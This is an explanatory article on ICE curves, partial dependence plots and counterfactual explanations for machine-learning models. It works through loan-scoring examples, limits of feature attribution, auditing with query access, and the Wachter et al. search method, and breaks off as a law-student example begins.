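# ICE curves and counterfactual explanations for describing how a model responds to changed inputs

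## Asking how a model would answer if an input were different

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is a graph of how a predictive model's output for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. A counterfactual explanation describes a specific change to the inputs and the different output the model would have given if that change had been made. Both are tools of interpretable machine learning, which aims to understand models that are too complicated to read directly. They come from work on tabular data, where each case is a row of named values such as income or age, and researchers now use them on language models too.

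Alex Goldstein and co-authors introduced ICE plots in a 2015 paper. Counterfactual explanations became widely known through a legal argument by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people rejected by an automated system to get a useful explanation without the company having to disclose its algorithm. Their standard example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace counterfactual explanations to a 2014 method by Martens and Provost for explaining how software classifies documents.

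### Models, features and queries

Both methods treat a model as a function that takes the values of its features, or input variables, and returns an output, which may be a number such as a credit score or a label such as "approve". *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025), a paper on a software package for interpreting models, calls methods of this kind model-agnostic. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they apply equally to a linear formula, a collection of decision trees or a neural network. They require only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the model's internals.

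Many classification models compute a score and then compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. The inputs at which the decision switches form the decision boundary. Fernández-Loría and colleagues insist on distinguishing the score from the decision, because the decision often depends on more than the model's estimate. For example, a lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high estimated risk of default if the interest rate is high enough.

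*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "counterfactual model behaviour" for what a model does at inputs other than the one observed. These counterfactuals are unusually easy to check because the model stays fixed and only the input changes. Anyone with query access can resubmit a loan application with a different income and look at the result, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug.

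### A loan decided by two features

Suppose a bank computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments,

with income in units of 10,000 euros, and approves a loan when the score is 5 or more. An applicant who earns 40,000 euros and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, and the bank refuses.

If we vary income alone and leave the two missed payments in place, the score is 0 at 30,000 euros, 2 at 40,000, 4 at 50,000 and 6 at 60,000, and it reaches the threshold of 5 at 55,000. If we instead keep income at 40,000 and vary missed payments, the scores for none, one, two and three missed payments are 8, 5, 2 and −1, so the decision changes when missed payments fall to one. The plots of these two series are the applicant's ICE curves. Some authors, including Asashiba and colleagues, call a single such line a ceteris paribus curve and use the name ICE for a plot of many lines, one per case. If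 the bank reveals its decision but not the score, each curve becomes a step at the same point where the decision changed before.

Each crossing point is a counterfactual explanation that changes one feature. The bank would have approved the application if the applicant had earned 55,000 euros, or had missed one payment instead of two. An ICE curve records the outputs for given inputs, while a counterfactual explanation starts from a desired output and finds inputs that produce it, preferably ones close to the original.

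However, a counterfactual explanation can include a combination of changes that no ICE curve shows. Take a second applicant, also on 40,000 euros, with three missed payments and a score of −1. This applicant would be approved with an income of 55,000 euros and two missed payments, since 11 − 6 = 5, but neither of their ICE curves includes that combination. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), which adapts ICE curves to display counterfactuals to users, notes that the graph can change only one feature at a time, while a table of counterfactual examples can change many. In the loan example, the full decision boundary runs through 25,000 euros with no missed payments, 40,000 with one, 55,000 with two and 70,000 with three. An ICE curve shows only the point on that boundary that can be reached by changing its one feature.

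### Why feature attribution does not answer the question

Many explanations of single predictions instead use feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. SHAP, probably the best-known method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It averages how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, over all the combinations of other features that might already be known. Integrated Gradients accumulates the model's rate of change along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. In general, such scores are not a guide to what would happen if a feature changed.

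The argument turns on two properties. A method is complete if the attributions for a case x add up to the difference between the model's output for x and a baseline, such as the average output over some reference data:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. Both properties seem like minimum requirements, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. For an additive model, in which each feature contributes a separate term, a feature's SHAP score is its term's value for the case minus that term's average. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also uses this known result.

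The loan score is additive, so each input's attribution is its term for the applicant minus the average of that term. Suppose the bank's reference applicants earn 40,000 euros and have missed one payment on average, which makes the average score 5. The income term is 8 for the refused applicant and 8 on average, so income gets an attribution of 0, even though a higher income would have won the loan. Missed payments get −6 − (−3) = −3. The attributions add up to −3, which is the gap between the applicant's score of 2 and the average of 5, as completeness requires.

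A very different model can produce the same attributions. Let model A be the bank's formula and let model B reward low incomes:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2 × income − 3 × missed payments | 16 − 2 × income − 3 × missed payments |
| Applicant's score | 2 | 2 |
| Average score | 5 | 5 |
| Attribution to income | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution to missed payments | −3 | −3 |
| Score if income were 55,000 euros | 5 (approve) | −1 (refuse) |

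Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions for both models when the average applicant is the reference input. Someone who knew only the scores and attributions could not tell model A from model B or determine whether a higher income would help or hurt the applicant.

The example depends on the applicant's income being equal to the average. If the average were 35,000 euros, income would get +1 under model A and −1 under model B, and anyone who knew that the bank used a linear formula could recover the slope exactly. This is why the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns rich classes of models. A flexible model can have any slope around 40,000 euros, because higher or lower scores for incomes far away can keep the average score, and with it the attribution, the same.

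The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The first hypothesis might be that a small rise in the applicant's income raises the model's score, and the second that it does not. A user looks at the attributions and picks one. The user's sensitivity is the probability of picking the first hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all models in the class for which it is true. Specificity is defined the same way for the second hypothesis. A user who ignores the attributions and picks the first hypothesis with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. For any complete and linear method and a sufficiently rich model class, no way of reading the attributions can raise that sum above 1, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to beat random guessing.

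Two assumptions make this compensation possible. The reference data must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class must contain models that combine either of the two local behaviours with suitable adjustments elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes moderately rich and note that neural networks easily qualify.

A worst-case result does not show how often trained models come close to the worst case. The same paper therefore also reports tests on trained models, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The results apply to tasks that people use attributions for: describing a model's behaviour around a case, spotting features it relies on spuriously, and finding recourse, meaning changes a person could make to get a better decision.

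Günther and colleagues later extended this result. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone does not. SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, but becomes informative when the depth has a known limit. Plain gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. The earlier theorem did not cover them because they are not complete.

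An ordinary counterfactual explanation, found by heuristic search, establishes the model's decision only at a single point. If nothing limits how irregular the model may be, it could approve at 55,000 euros and refuse at 56,000. A counterfactual is more informative if it comes with a guarantee that no closer one exists, because every input nearer to the original must then keep the original decision. However, Günther and colleagues observe that practical implementations offer no such guarantee.

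A simpler problem with attributions is that they divide up a score, while the person affected faces a decision. Suppose an applicant earns 90,000 euros and has missed two payments, for a score of 12. The missed payments still get an attribution of −3, but the bank approves the application, and would do so with anything from zero to four missed payments. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe the reverse situation, a refusal in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. The weights don't show whether changing one of the two would be enough for approval, whether both would have to change, or whether the applicant would be refused even then.

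Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then querying it repeatedly at inputs relevant to that question. Repeated queries are nearly free for a small tabular model on one's own computer, but may be expensive on a service that charges for each one. When the task is well defined, this approach can outperform many of the more elaborate attribution methods. An ICE curve is a simple, systematic example of it. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* notes that SHAP and similar methods do not show how sensitive a prediction is to local changes, and that one-feature curves can fill that gap. The curves complement attributions more than they compete with them, since they do not divide the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction among the features.

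### Facts about the model and facts about the world

The loan example shows that the bank's formula would approve the same application with 55,000 euros in the income field. It does not show that people who earn 55,000 euros repay more reliably, or that a better-paid job would leave this applicant's record of missed payments unchanged. Wachter and colleagues make this point by comparing a model's output to a belief, which can depend on something that has no bearing on the truth. If a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, it is true that he would not have trusted her under another star sign, but this only describes how he decides whom to trust.

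Fernández-Loría and colleagues use "cause" in a narrow sense. Changing the input observably causes the system to change its decision, but this does not establish causes in the process that generated the data. Attributions are even further from causal claims about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that most of them compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold. Molnar's chapter points out that curves are so easy to show to non-experts that a mistaken causal reading may be more likely than with other methods.

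### Audits and their participants

Questions about how a model would respond to a different input are most pressing when someone has to judge a model they didn't build. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether a system complies with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines set beforehand. For a lender, the standard might be a rule against treating two groups of applicants differently.

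*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts participants in AI auditing by the access they typically have. A company's own teams have full access, including to the training process. Trusted third-party auditors have partial access under controlled conditions, and regulators have partial or sometimes full access. Outside researchers, civil-society groups and ordinary users have only query access. All of these groups can use ICE curves and many counterfactual searches, because these methods need only query access.

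How much an auditor can learn this way depends on how many queries they can make. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats queries as a separate resource, alongside access to internals and computing power, and finds that more queries can make up for less access in some audits. Companies have reasons to limit queries, because outsiders can use them to reverse-engineer characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train a copy of it.

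## How ICE curves are computed and read

The following steps for computing ICE curves come from *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014), the preprint of the 2015 paper that introduced the curves.

1. Choose a feature and a list of values for it to take, called the grid.
2. Take one case and make a copy of it for each grid value, with that value in place of the case's own. Leave all other features unchanged.
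3. Submit the copies to the model and record the outputs.
4. Plot the outputs against the grid values and join the points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other cases.

SLDS-LMU's *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE) Plot*, a set of lecture slides from a group at LMU Munich, works through a dataset of three cases with three features. The grid for the first feature, x₁, is 1, 2 and 3, so the model answers nine queries:

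| Case | Output at x₁ = 1 | Output at x₁ = 2 | Output at x₁ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (x₂ = 4, x₃ = 7) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 (x₂ = 5, x₃ = 8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 (x₂ = 6, x₃ = 9) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Each of the first three rows is an ICE curve. The last row, which averages each column, is the partial dependence plot (PDP), an older tool that the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. In symbols, let v be a value of the chosen feature and let zᵢ stand for everything else about case i. The ICE curve of case i is

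fᵢ(v) = f(v, zᵢ),

and the PDP is the mean of the N curves:

PD(v) = [f₁(v) + f₂(v) + … + f_N(v)] / N.

The name "individual conditional expectation" comes from statistics, where a conditional expectation is the average outcome among cases with given feature values. Many models estimate this average, and an ICE curve shows how the estimate changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed at one individual's values.

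With N cases and K grid values, the plot for one feature takes N × K queries. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) points out that a PDP takes just as many, since it averages the same outputs. Anyone who has computed a PDP can therefore draw the individual curves without querying the model again. The original algorithm uses every observed value of the feature as its grid, which means N² queries, or a million for 1,000 cases. A grid of 20 values reduces that to 20,000, and an applicant who only wants their own curve needs 20.

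The usual grids are evenly spaced values, a random sample of the observed values, or their quantiles (the values that cut the observed data into equally large groups). Random samples and quantiles roughly follow the feature's distribution, so a few outliers don't stretch the grid into regions with almost no data (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*). But these grids have few points at rare values. With any grid, some copies may combine values that never occur together. The plot also doesn't show what the model does between grid points, so if the output jumps from 0 to 1 between two of them, the line joining them looks like a steady rise.

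A single curve shows whether the output rises, falls, levels off or changes only past some threshold. Pateras, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Factor Importance with Explainable AI Model for Macrophage Immune Cell Polarization*, used ICE curves and PDPs, together with SHAP, on a neural network that imitates a simulation of immune cells. They found that the predicted output of STAT1, a protein that drives inflammation, rose sharply only once inflammatory signals had built up. The threshold is only a hypothesis about real cells, and they present their results as a way to choose what to test in the laboratory.

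### How an average can hide opposite effects

The case for plotting individual curves rests on a simulation in which the PDP gives the wrong impression. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where 1[X₃ ≥ 0] equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The formula contains an interaction, because the effect of X₂ depends on X₃. If X₃ is negative, the last feature term vanishes and Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. If X₃ is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = +5.

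Take two cases with X₁ = 0, one on each side of the divide, and ignore the noise:

| X₂ | Y if X₃ = −0.5 | Y if X₃ = 0.5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Both curves move by 10 units across the range, but their average stays constant. The same cancellation happens in the full dataset because about half of the simulated cases fall on each side. Goldstein and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, on the 1,000 cases. Its PDP for X₂ was nearly flat, as if X₂ were irrelevant, but the ICE plot showed two bundles of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

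The slope of the PDP depends on the mix of cases as well as on the formula. If a share p of the cases has X₃ ≥ 0, the slope is −5 + 10p, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 3 when p is 0.8. Two analysts who query the same model with different datasets can therefore draw different PDPs that are both correct. The ICE curve of a particular case doesn't vary in this way, because it is computed from that case alone.

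### Parallel, diverging and crossing curves

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, explain ICE plots by how the curves lie relative to each other. Parallel curves mean that changing the feature has the same effect on every case. This happens when the model has the form

f(v, z) = g(v) + h(z),

because the other features then only shift the curve up or down. The bank's loan formula is an example. An applicant with three missed payments has an income curve 3 points below that of an applicant with two, at every income. In the table from the lecture slides, the curves of cases 1 and 2 are parallel, 0.2 apart at every grid value.

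Diverging curves mean the feature matters more for some cases than for others. If the bank gave 2 points per 10,000 euros to applicants with a clean record and only 1 point to the rest, their income curves would spread apart as income rose. When two curves cross, the model's ranking of the two cases reverses. Crossing always implies an interaction, but interacting features can also produce curves that never meet, such as one that rises and another that falls, if they start far enough apart.

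Parallel income curves show that income doesn't interact with any other feature, at least over the cases and income values plotted. They don't show whether the other features interact with each other, because h(z), the part of the prediction that depends on those features, can take any form.

The shape of ICE curves also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers add up their terms as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome) and then convert the total to a probability. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising them from −3 to −2 raises it only from 5% to 12%. Curves that are parallel in log-odds therefore may not be parallel when plotted as probabilities. Goldstein and colleagues used log-odds when they examined a model of diabetes risk, which avoids mistaking this effect of the scale for an interaction between inputs.

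### Centred and derivative curves

On a crowded plot, differences in level make differences in shape hard to see. A centred ICE plot removes them by subtracting each curve's own value at a reference point v*:

fᵢ,centred(v) = fᵢ(v) − fᵢ(v*).

All curves then pass through zero at v*, and the height of a curve elsewhere is the total change in that case's output since the reference point. Goldstein and colleagues found the feature's lowest or highest observed value easiest to read as v*, while Palar and colleagues use its mean. With v* = 1, the three curves in the lecture slides become

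0, 0.2, 0.3 for case 1,

0, 0.2, 0.3 for case 2, and

0, 0.4, 0.5 for case 3.

The first two now coincide. Case 3 differs only because its output rises more between 1 and 2.

Centring can make differences between curves much easier to see. Goldstein and colleagues used a well-known dataset of Boston house prices to train a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the median home price in each census tract. The PDP for the age of the homes was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight decline. After centring, some curves clearly rose and others fell, and the differences between them reached about 14% of the observed range of prices. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested a reason. Predicted prices tended to rise with age in tracts where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall in the other tracts.

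A derivative ICE plot goes a step further and shows the slope of each curve:

fᵢ′(v) = ∂f(v, zᵢ)/∂v.

If the model is additive in the feature, the slope is g′(v) for every case and all the derivative curves merge into one line. Where the feature interacts with others, the curves separate. The standard deviation of the slopes at each value of v therefore indicates where in the feature's range the interaction occurs. In the Boston data, the slopes were close to zero for all tracts at ages below about 60. Above that age, they were positive for some tracts and negative for others.

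The simulation's ICE curves for X₃ give a sharper example than those for X₂. According to the formula, each case's curve is flat on both sides of zero, with a jump of 10X₂ at zero. A case with X₂ = 0.8 jumps up by 8 and a case with X₂ = −0.8 drops by 8. These changes cancel on average, so the PDP is again flat. Away from zero, every curve has a slope of zero, so the slopes don't distinguish the cases. In the trained model, Goldstein and colleagues found that the slopes varied widely where X₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, which they called the region of interaction.

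When X₂ is on the horizontal axis instead, the same interaction produces slopes of about −5 or +5 over the whole range, so their standard deviation is about 5 everywhere and no region stands out. A peak in the standard deviation shows where along the plotted feature an interaction occurs, but not which other feature is involved.

Derivative plots need some care because the slopes are estimates. The output of a model built from decision trees changes in steps, with a slope that is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps. Goldstein and colleagues therefore smoothed each curve before computing its derivative, so the width of a region of interaction depends partly on the smoothing.

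### A flat average in a depression trial

A treatment with no average benefit may still help some patients and harm others. Goldstein and colleagues looked for this pattern in data from a clinical trial for depression. They excluded patients on placebo, leaving 156 who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, where lower scores mean less depression. In an ordinary additive model, the difference between the two treatments had not been statistically significant.

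They then trained BART, a flexible model that sums many decision trees, on the treatment and 37 covariates (other features, such as age, income and medical history). Treatment has two values, so the grid had two points and each ICE curve was a line between the predicted scores under therapy and under paroxetine. The plot needed only 312 predictions.

The PDP was flat, but the individual lines crossed. When each line was set to zero at cognitive therapy, its value at paroxetine ranged from about −3 (a predicted score 3 points better on the drug) to +3 (3 points worse). Goldstein and colleagues describe this spread, which is almost 20% of the range of observed scores, as highly clinically significant. In general, the model predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

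Each line connects a prediction for the treatment the patient received to a prediction for the one they did not, so the trial can't directly confirm any individual difference. The model explained about 40% of the variation in outcomes in its own training data, where flexible models look better than they are. A model this flexible could have produced crossing lines from noise.

ICE plots can also show differences between models trained on the same data. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that protects them at first and harms them later, then trained a random survival forest and a Cox model to predict survival. The Cox model is the standard statistical method, and in its usual form it assumes that a treatment's relative effect on risk is constant over time. They plotted each patient's predicted survival over time with and without treatment, and only the forest's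 curves showed the early benefit turning into harm. They could judge which model was right because they had written the rule that generated the data, but in a real trial that rule is unknown.

### Interactions in the model and in the data

Goldstein and colleagues give two reasons to care about an interaction that appears in an ICE plot. People who will use the model or be subject to its decisions should care about any interaction it contains, because the interaction affects future outputs even if the model learned it from noise. A scientist wants to know whether the interaction also exists in the process that generated the data. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues propose a line-up test, which adapts other statisticians' earlier work on testing what people see in graphs.

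The test starts by assuming that the chosen feature doesn't interact with the others, so the outcome equals g(feature) + h(other features) + noise. The analyst fits a model of this additive form to the real data and keeps the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the fitted ones. The analyst then shuffles the residuals, or just their signs, and adds them back to the fitted values. The resulting artificial dataset resembles the real one but has no such interaction. Finally, the analyst trains the original type of model on the artificial data and draws its ICE plot.

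Doing this 19 times produces 19 plots in which any apparent interaction is spurious. The analyst hides the real plot among them and asks a viewer to find the odd one out. If the real data contain no interaction, the real plot is the same kind as the others, so the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice is therefore significant at the 0.05 level. Viewers don't need to know what kind of difference to look for, but they must not have seen the real plot before.

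In the depression trial, the real plot stood out from the other 19, so Goldstein and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the treatment effect was additive. The result was weaker for a second dataset of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines, in which a neural network predicted tasters' ratings from chemical measurements. The predicted rating rose with pH for high-alcohol wines and mostly fell for low-alcohol ones. But one of the artificial plots looked almost as extreme as the real one, so Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the data gave only modest evidence of an interaction.

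The size of the differences would have suggested the opposite ranking. Predicted wine ratings varied by roughly 40% of the observed range as pH changed, twice the share in the depression trial. A dramatic plot may simply be typical of this type of model. However, a flexible model doesn't always produce interactions that are absent from the data. In another simulation, Goldstein and colleagues generated data from X₁² + X₂ plus noise and fitted a model that allowed for an interaction term. The ICE curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas, so the term correctly had little effect on the predictions.

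The line-up test's result depends on how well the additive model fits, since a poor fit makes the artificial data a poor comparison. Goldstein and colleagues seem to have judged the plots themselves, and they report no trial with independent viewers. The test also requires retraining the model 19 times, using the training data and the learning algorithm. So an outside auditor who can only query a lender's model can check whether it contains an interaction between income and postcode, but can't use this test to check whether the lender's data support that interaction.

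### Summarising many curves

With hundreds of cases, the curves in an ICE plot overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore advise against plotting too many cases, and Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the wine curves. Plotting a random sample is the simplest remedy, although it can miss a small group of cases that the model treats differently. Colouring the curves by a second feature works well if the analyst guesses the right one.

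Another option is to sort the curves into groups and draw an average curve for each. Britton's *VINE* (2019) does this with a clustering algorithm that groups similar curves without using the cases' features. Measuring similarity by the ordinary distance between two curves' points produced groups that any human would have called wrong, probably because this distance responds to level more than to shape. By this measure, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 is close to one that falls from 1 to 0 and far from one that rises from 10 to 11. Comparing slopes instead puts the two rising curves together.

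Clustering similar curves still doesn't show why they are similar. *REPID* (2022) makes this criticism of ICE and derivative plots in general, which reveal an interaction without identifying the features responsible. It therefore groups cases by splitting them on the interacting feature. In the simulation above, a split at X₃ = 0 would give one group with a slope of −5 and another with a slope of +5, and would identify X₃ as the feature responsible for the difference. In an example from the same paper, two of the clusters found by *VINE* mixed curves of different shapes, so the average curves represented those shapes poorly.

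Palar and colleagues reduce ICE curves to numbers so that engineers can rank features automatically. They compute the standard deviation of the output along each curve, which is large if the output changes a lot as the feature varies. The average of these standard deviations over all cases measures the feature's importance, and their standard deviation measures how much the feature's influence varies between cases. An older method uses only the standard deviation along the partial dependence plot.

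They tried the measures on Goldstein and colleagues' formula, without noise and with 10,000 curves:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation along the PDP | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average standard deviation along the ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Variation of that standard deviation between cases | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

The older method ranks X₁ as the most important of the three features and gives X₂ almost no importance. Measuring how much each ICE curve moves and then averaging those amounts corrects this, because opposite movements no longer cancel.

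The zero in the last row for X₂ is misleading. X₂ has the strongest interaction possible in this formula, but a line with slope −5 varies exactly as much as a line with slope +5, so the measure shows no difference between cases. Palar and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the curves as well. They also propose a third number, based on the correlation between each ICE curve and the PDP, meant to detect changes of direction. Correlation with a flat line is undefined, so they don't use this number for X₂ or X₃.

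Comparing the first two rows is more useful. Averaging curves can cancel movement but never add any, so the PDP can't vary more than the ICE curves do on average. If it varies less, there must be an interaction. If the two are equal, there may still be an interaction, although Palar and colleagues treat equality as a sign that there is none. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 for half of the cases and slope 3 for the rest. The PDP has a slope of 2, and the two measures agree exactly, although the feature matters three times as much for some cases as for others. The variation between cases would reveal this interaction. The curves are guaranteed to be parallel only if the first two numbers are equal and the third is zero.

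None of the three numbers shows which features interact, so Palar and colleagues use Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of the output among features and pairs of features. In the simulation, these indices attribute about 99% of the variance to the pair X₂ and X₃. The two approaches also complemented each other on a model of the load on a wind turbine's tower. Wind speed had the largest average effect, but the effects of wind direction and wave height varied more from case to case. The pairwise measures showed that these two interacted most strongly with each other.

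Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, object that ICE curves show variation without revealing the structure behind it. Their example is the function

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃),

with independent features and an average x₃ of −1. The factor 1 + x₃ is then zero on average, so the PDP for x₁ is zero everywhere. The ICE curve of each case is a parabola a · x₁², where a = x₂(1 + x₃). With x₂ = −2, it opens upwards if x₃ is −1.5 (a = 1) and downwards if x₃ is −0.5 (a = −1). Liu and Hiabu trained three kinds of model on simulated data from this function. All three had PDPs close to zero and a wide fan of parabolas in both directions, which they call the "spaghetti plot" problem.

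Some critics accept that a fan of ICE curves reveals an effect hidden by the average, but object that the procedure returns a family of curves for any model without showing whether the underlying function adds or multiplies its parts. To get a single summary, an analyst has to choose a way to aggregate the curves and justify that choice.

This goes slightly too far, since parallel curves do show that a model is additive in the plotted feature. The product in their example can also be seen in the curves. Dividing each curve by its own value at x₁ = 1 turns every parabola into x₁², as expected if x₁ only multiplies the rest. But an analyst has to think of that check, and with real data there may be no such simple pattern. The measures of Palar and colleagues illustrate the objection, because they would show that x₁ matters and that its influence varies but would not indicate a product.

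Liu and Hiabu propose training a different model, built from products of one-feature functions, whose structure analysts can read from its components. It had the lowest error of the interpretable models on 5 of 27 benchmark datasets. However, several different sets of components can produce the same predictions. The approach also helps only people who can choose the model, so someone examining a bank's existing system has to work with that system's curves.

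## How counterfactual explanations are found

The loan formula has only two features, so its counterfactuals are easy to work out by hand. Finding them for a model with dozens of features requires a search program, which needs a precise definition of what to look for.

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the score the model would have returned if some features had had different values and all the others had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one decision, since an applicant refused at 40,000 euros might have been approved at 70,000 or at a million. In their view, the ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible.

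Counterfactual explanations take the idea of closeness from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals in 1973 in terms of the "closest possible world". Roughly, he held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds that contain A but otherwise differ least from ours. Lewis starts from the change A and works out the result, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from the result and works back to the change. Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between worlds, but anyone who explains a model this way has to choose a formula for distance, and different formulas can give different explanations.

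### The search as an optimisation problem

Let x be the actual input, x′ a changed input, f the model and y′ the wanted output. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term measures the gap between the output and the target, d is the distance between the changed input and the original, and λ (lambda) sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. The problem is similar to training a model, except that the program adjusts the input and keeps the model's internal weights fixed, rather than fitting the weights to fixed data.

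In practice, the program solves the problem for a small λ, raises λ and solves it again, until the output is close enough to the target. Take the applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and three missed payments, whose score is −1, and suppose the program may change only income. If each extra 10,000 euros adds 1 to the distance, a rise of t units of 10,000 euros gives the objective

λ(6 − 2t)² + t,

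which is smallest at t = 3 − 1/(8λ), or at t = 0 if that value is negative.

| λ | Income found (euros) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 40,000 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 57,500 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 68,750 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 69,875 | 4.975 |

With a very small λ, leaving the input unchanged minimizes the objective. As λ grows, the answer approaches 70,000 euros, where the score is exactly 5, but never reaches it. The bank would still refuse an applicant with 69,875 euros, so a program that uses this objective has to aim slightly past the threshold or check the decision at the end. The squared gap also penalizes overshooting, so a score of 8 is penalized as much as a score of 2, although the bank would approve the first and refuse the second.

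Wachter and colleagues solve the problem with Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Adam follows the gradient, the direction in which the objective changes fastest, so it needs a model with smooth outputs and some access to the model's internals. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternative explanations. Only an exact search, which takes much more computation, can prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

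The method ignores causal links between features, such as the link between age and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that the explanations can help people find mistakes in the data held about them, and mistakes in separate fields of a record are often independent. They also think few companies could build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public.

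### Choosing a distance

A distance measure has to put features with different units on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues do this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median absolute difference between the cases' values and the feature's median. For incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 90,000 euros, the median is 40,000 and the deviations are 20,000, 10,000, 0, 10,000 and 50,000, so the MAD is 10,000. If the highest earner made 900,000 instead, the MAD would stay the same, while the standard deviation would grow more than tenfold.

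Their preferred distance adds up the changes in all features, each divided by its MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

This is a weighted L1 distance, also called the Manhattan distance. A change adds less to the distance if the feature varies a lot in the data. The formula fails if more than half of the cases share the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero. This could easily happen with missed payments, so software needs a substitute for such features.

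The L1 distance tends to favour changing few features. Suppose that in the loan example the MAD is 10,000 euros for income and one for missed payments. The applicant needs 6 more points. An extra 10,000 euros of income adds 2 points and one fewer missed payment adds 3, and either change adds 1 to the distance. Under the L1 distance, this amount stays the same however much a feature has already changed, so the solution with the smallest distance changes only missed payments, from three to one.

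The result is different if the program minimises the sum of the squared changes. Each further unit of change in the same feature then adds more to the total than the last, so spreading the change over both features gives a smaller total. The closest point on the decision boundary now has an income of about 49,200 euros and 1.6 missed payments, a number that no applicant can have.

The scale matters as much as the type of distance. If incomes varied more among the bank's other applicants and had a MAD of 20,000 euros, a rise to 70,000 euros would be a distance of only 1.5, compared with 2 for removing two missed payments. The closest counterfactual would then be a higher income, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

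### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues show these effects with a dataset about American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from three features: grade-point average (GPA) before law school, score on the LSAT entrance exam, and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Fairness researchers use this dataset because models trained on it tend to be biased against black students. The network has 941 weights, too many to explain one by one. Its scores are scaled so that 0 is the average. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0.

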